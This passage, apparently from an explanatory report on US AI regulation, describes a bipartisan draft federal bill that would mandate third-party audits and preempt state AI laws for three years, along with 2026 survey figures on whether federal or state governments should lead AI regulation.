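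Congress could replace some of these laws with a national one. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would require third-party audits and override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). Supporters of independent testing would gain from the audits, which California doesn't require. But the final bill could keep the override and weaken the audits, leaving less binding law than before.

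In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 52% of Americans said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said state governments should, and 33% were not sure. But people who want the federal government to lead don't necessarily want it to cancel state laws while its own rules are still voluntary.
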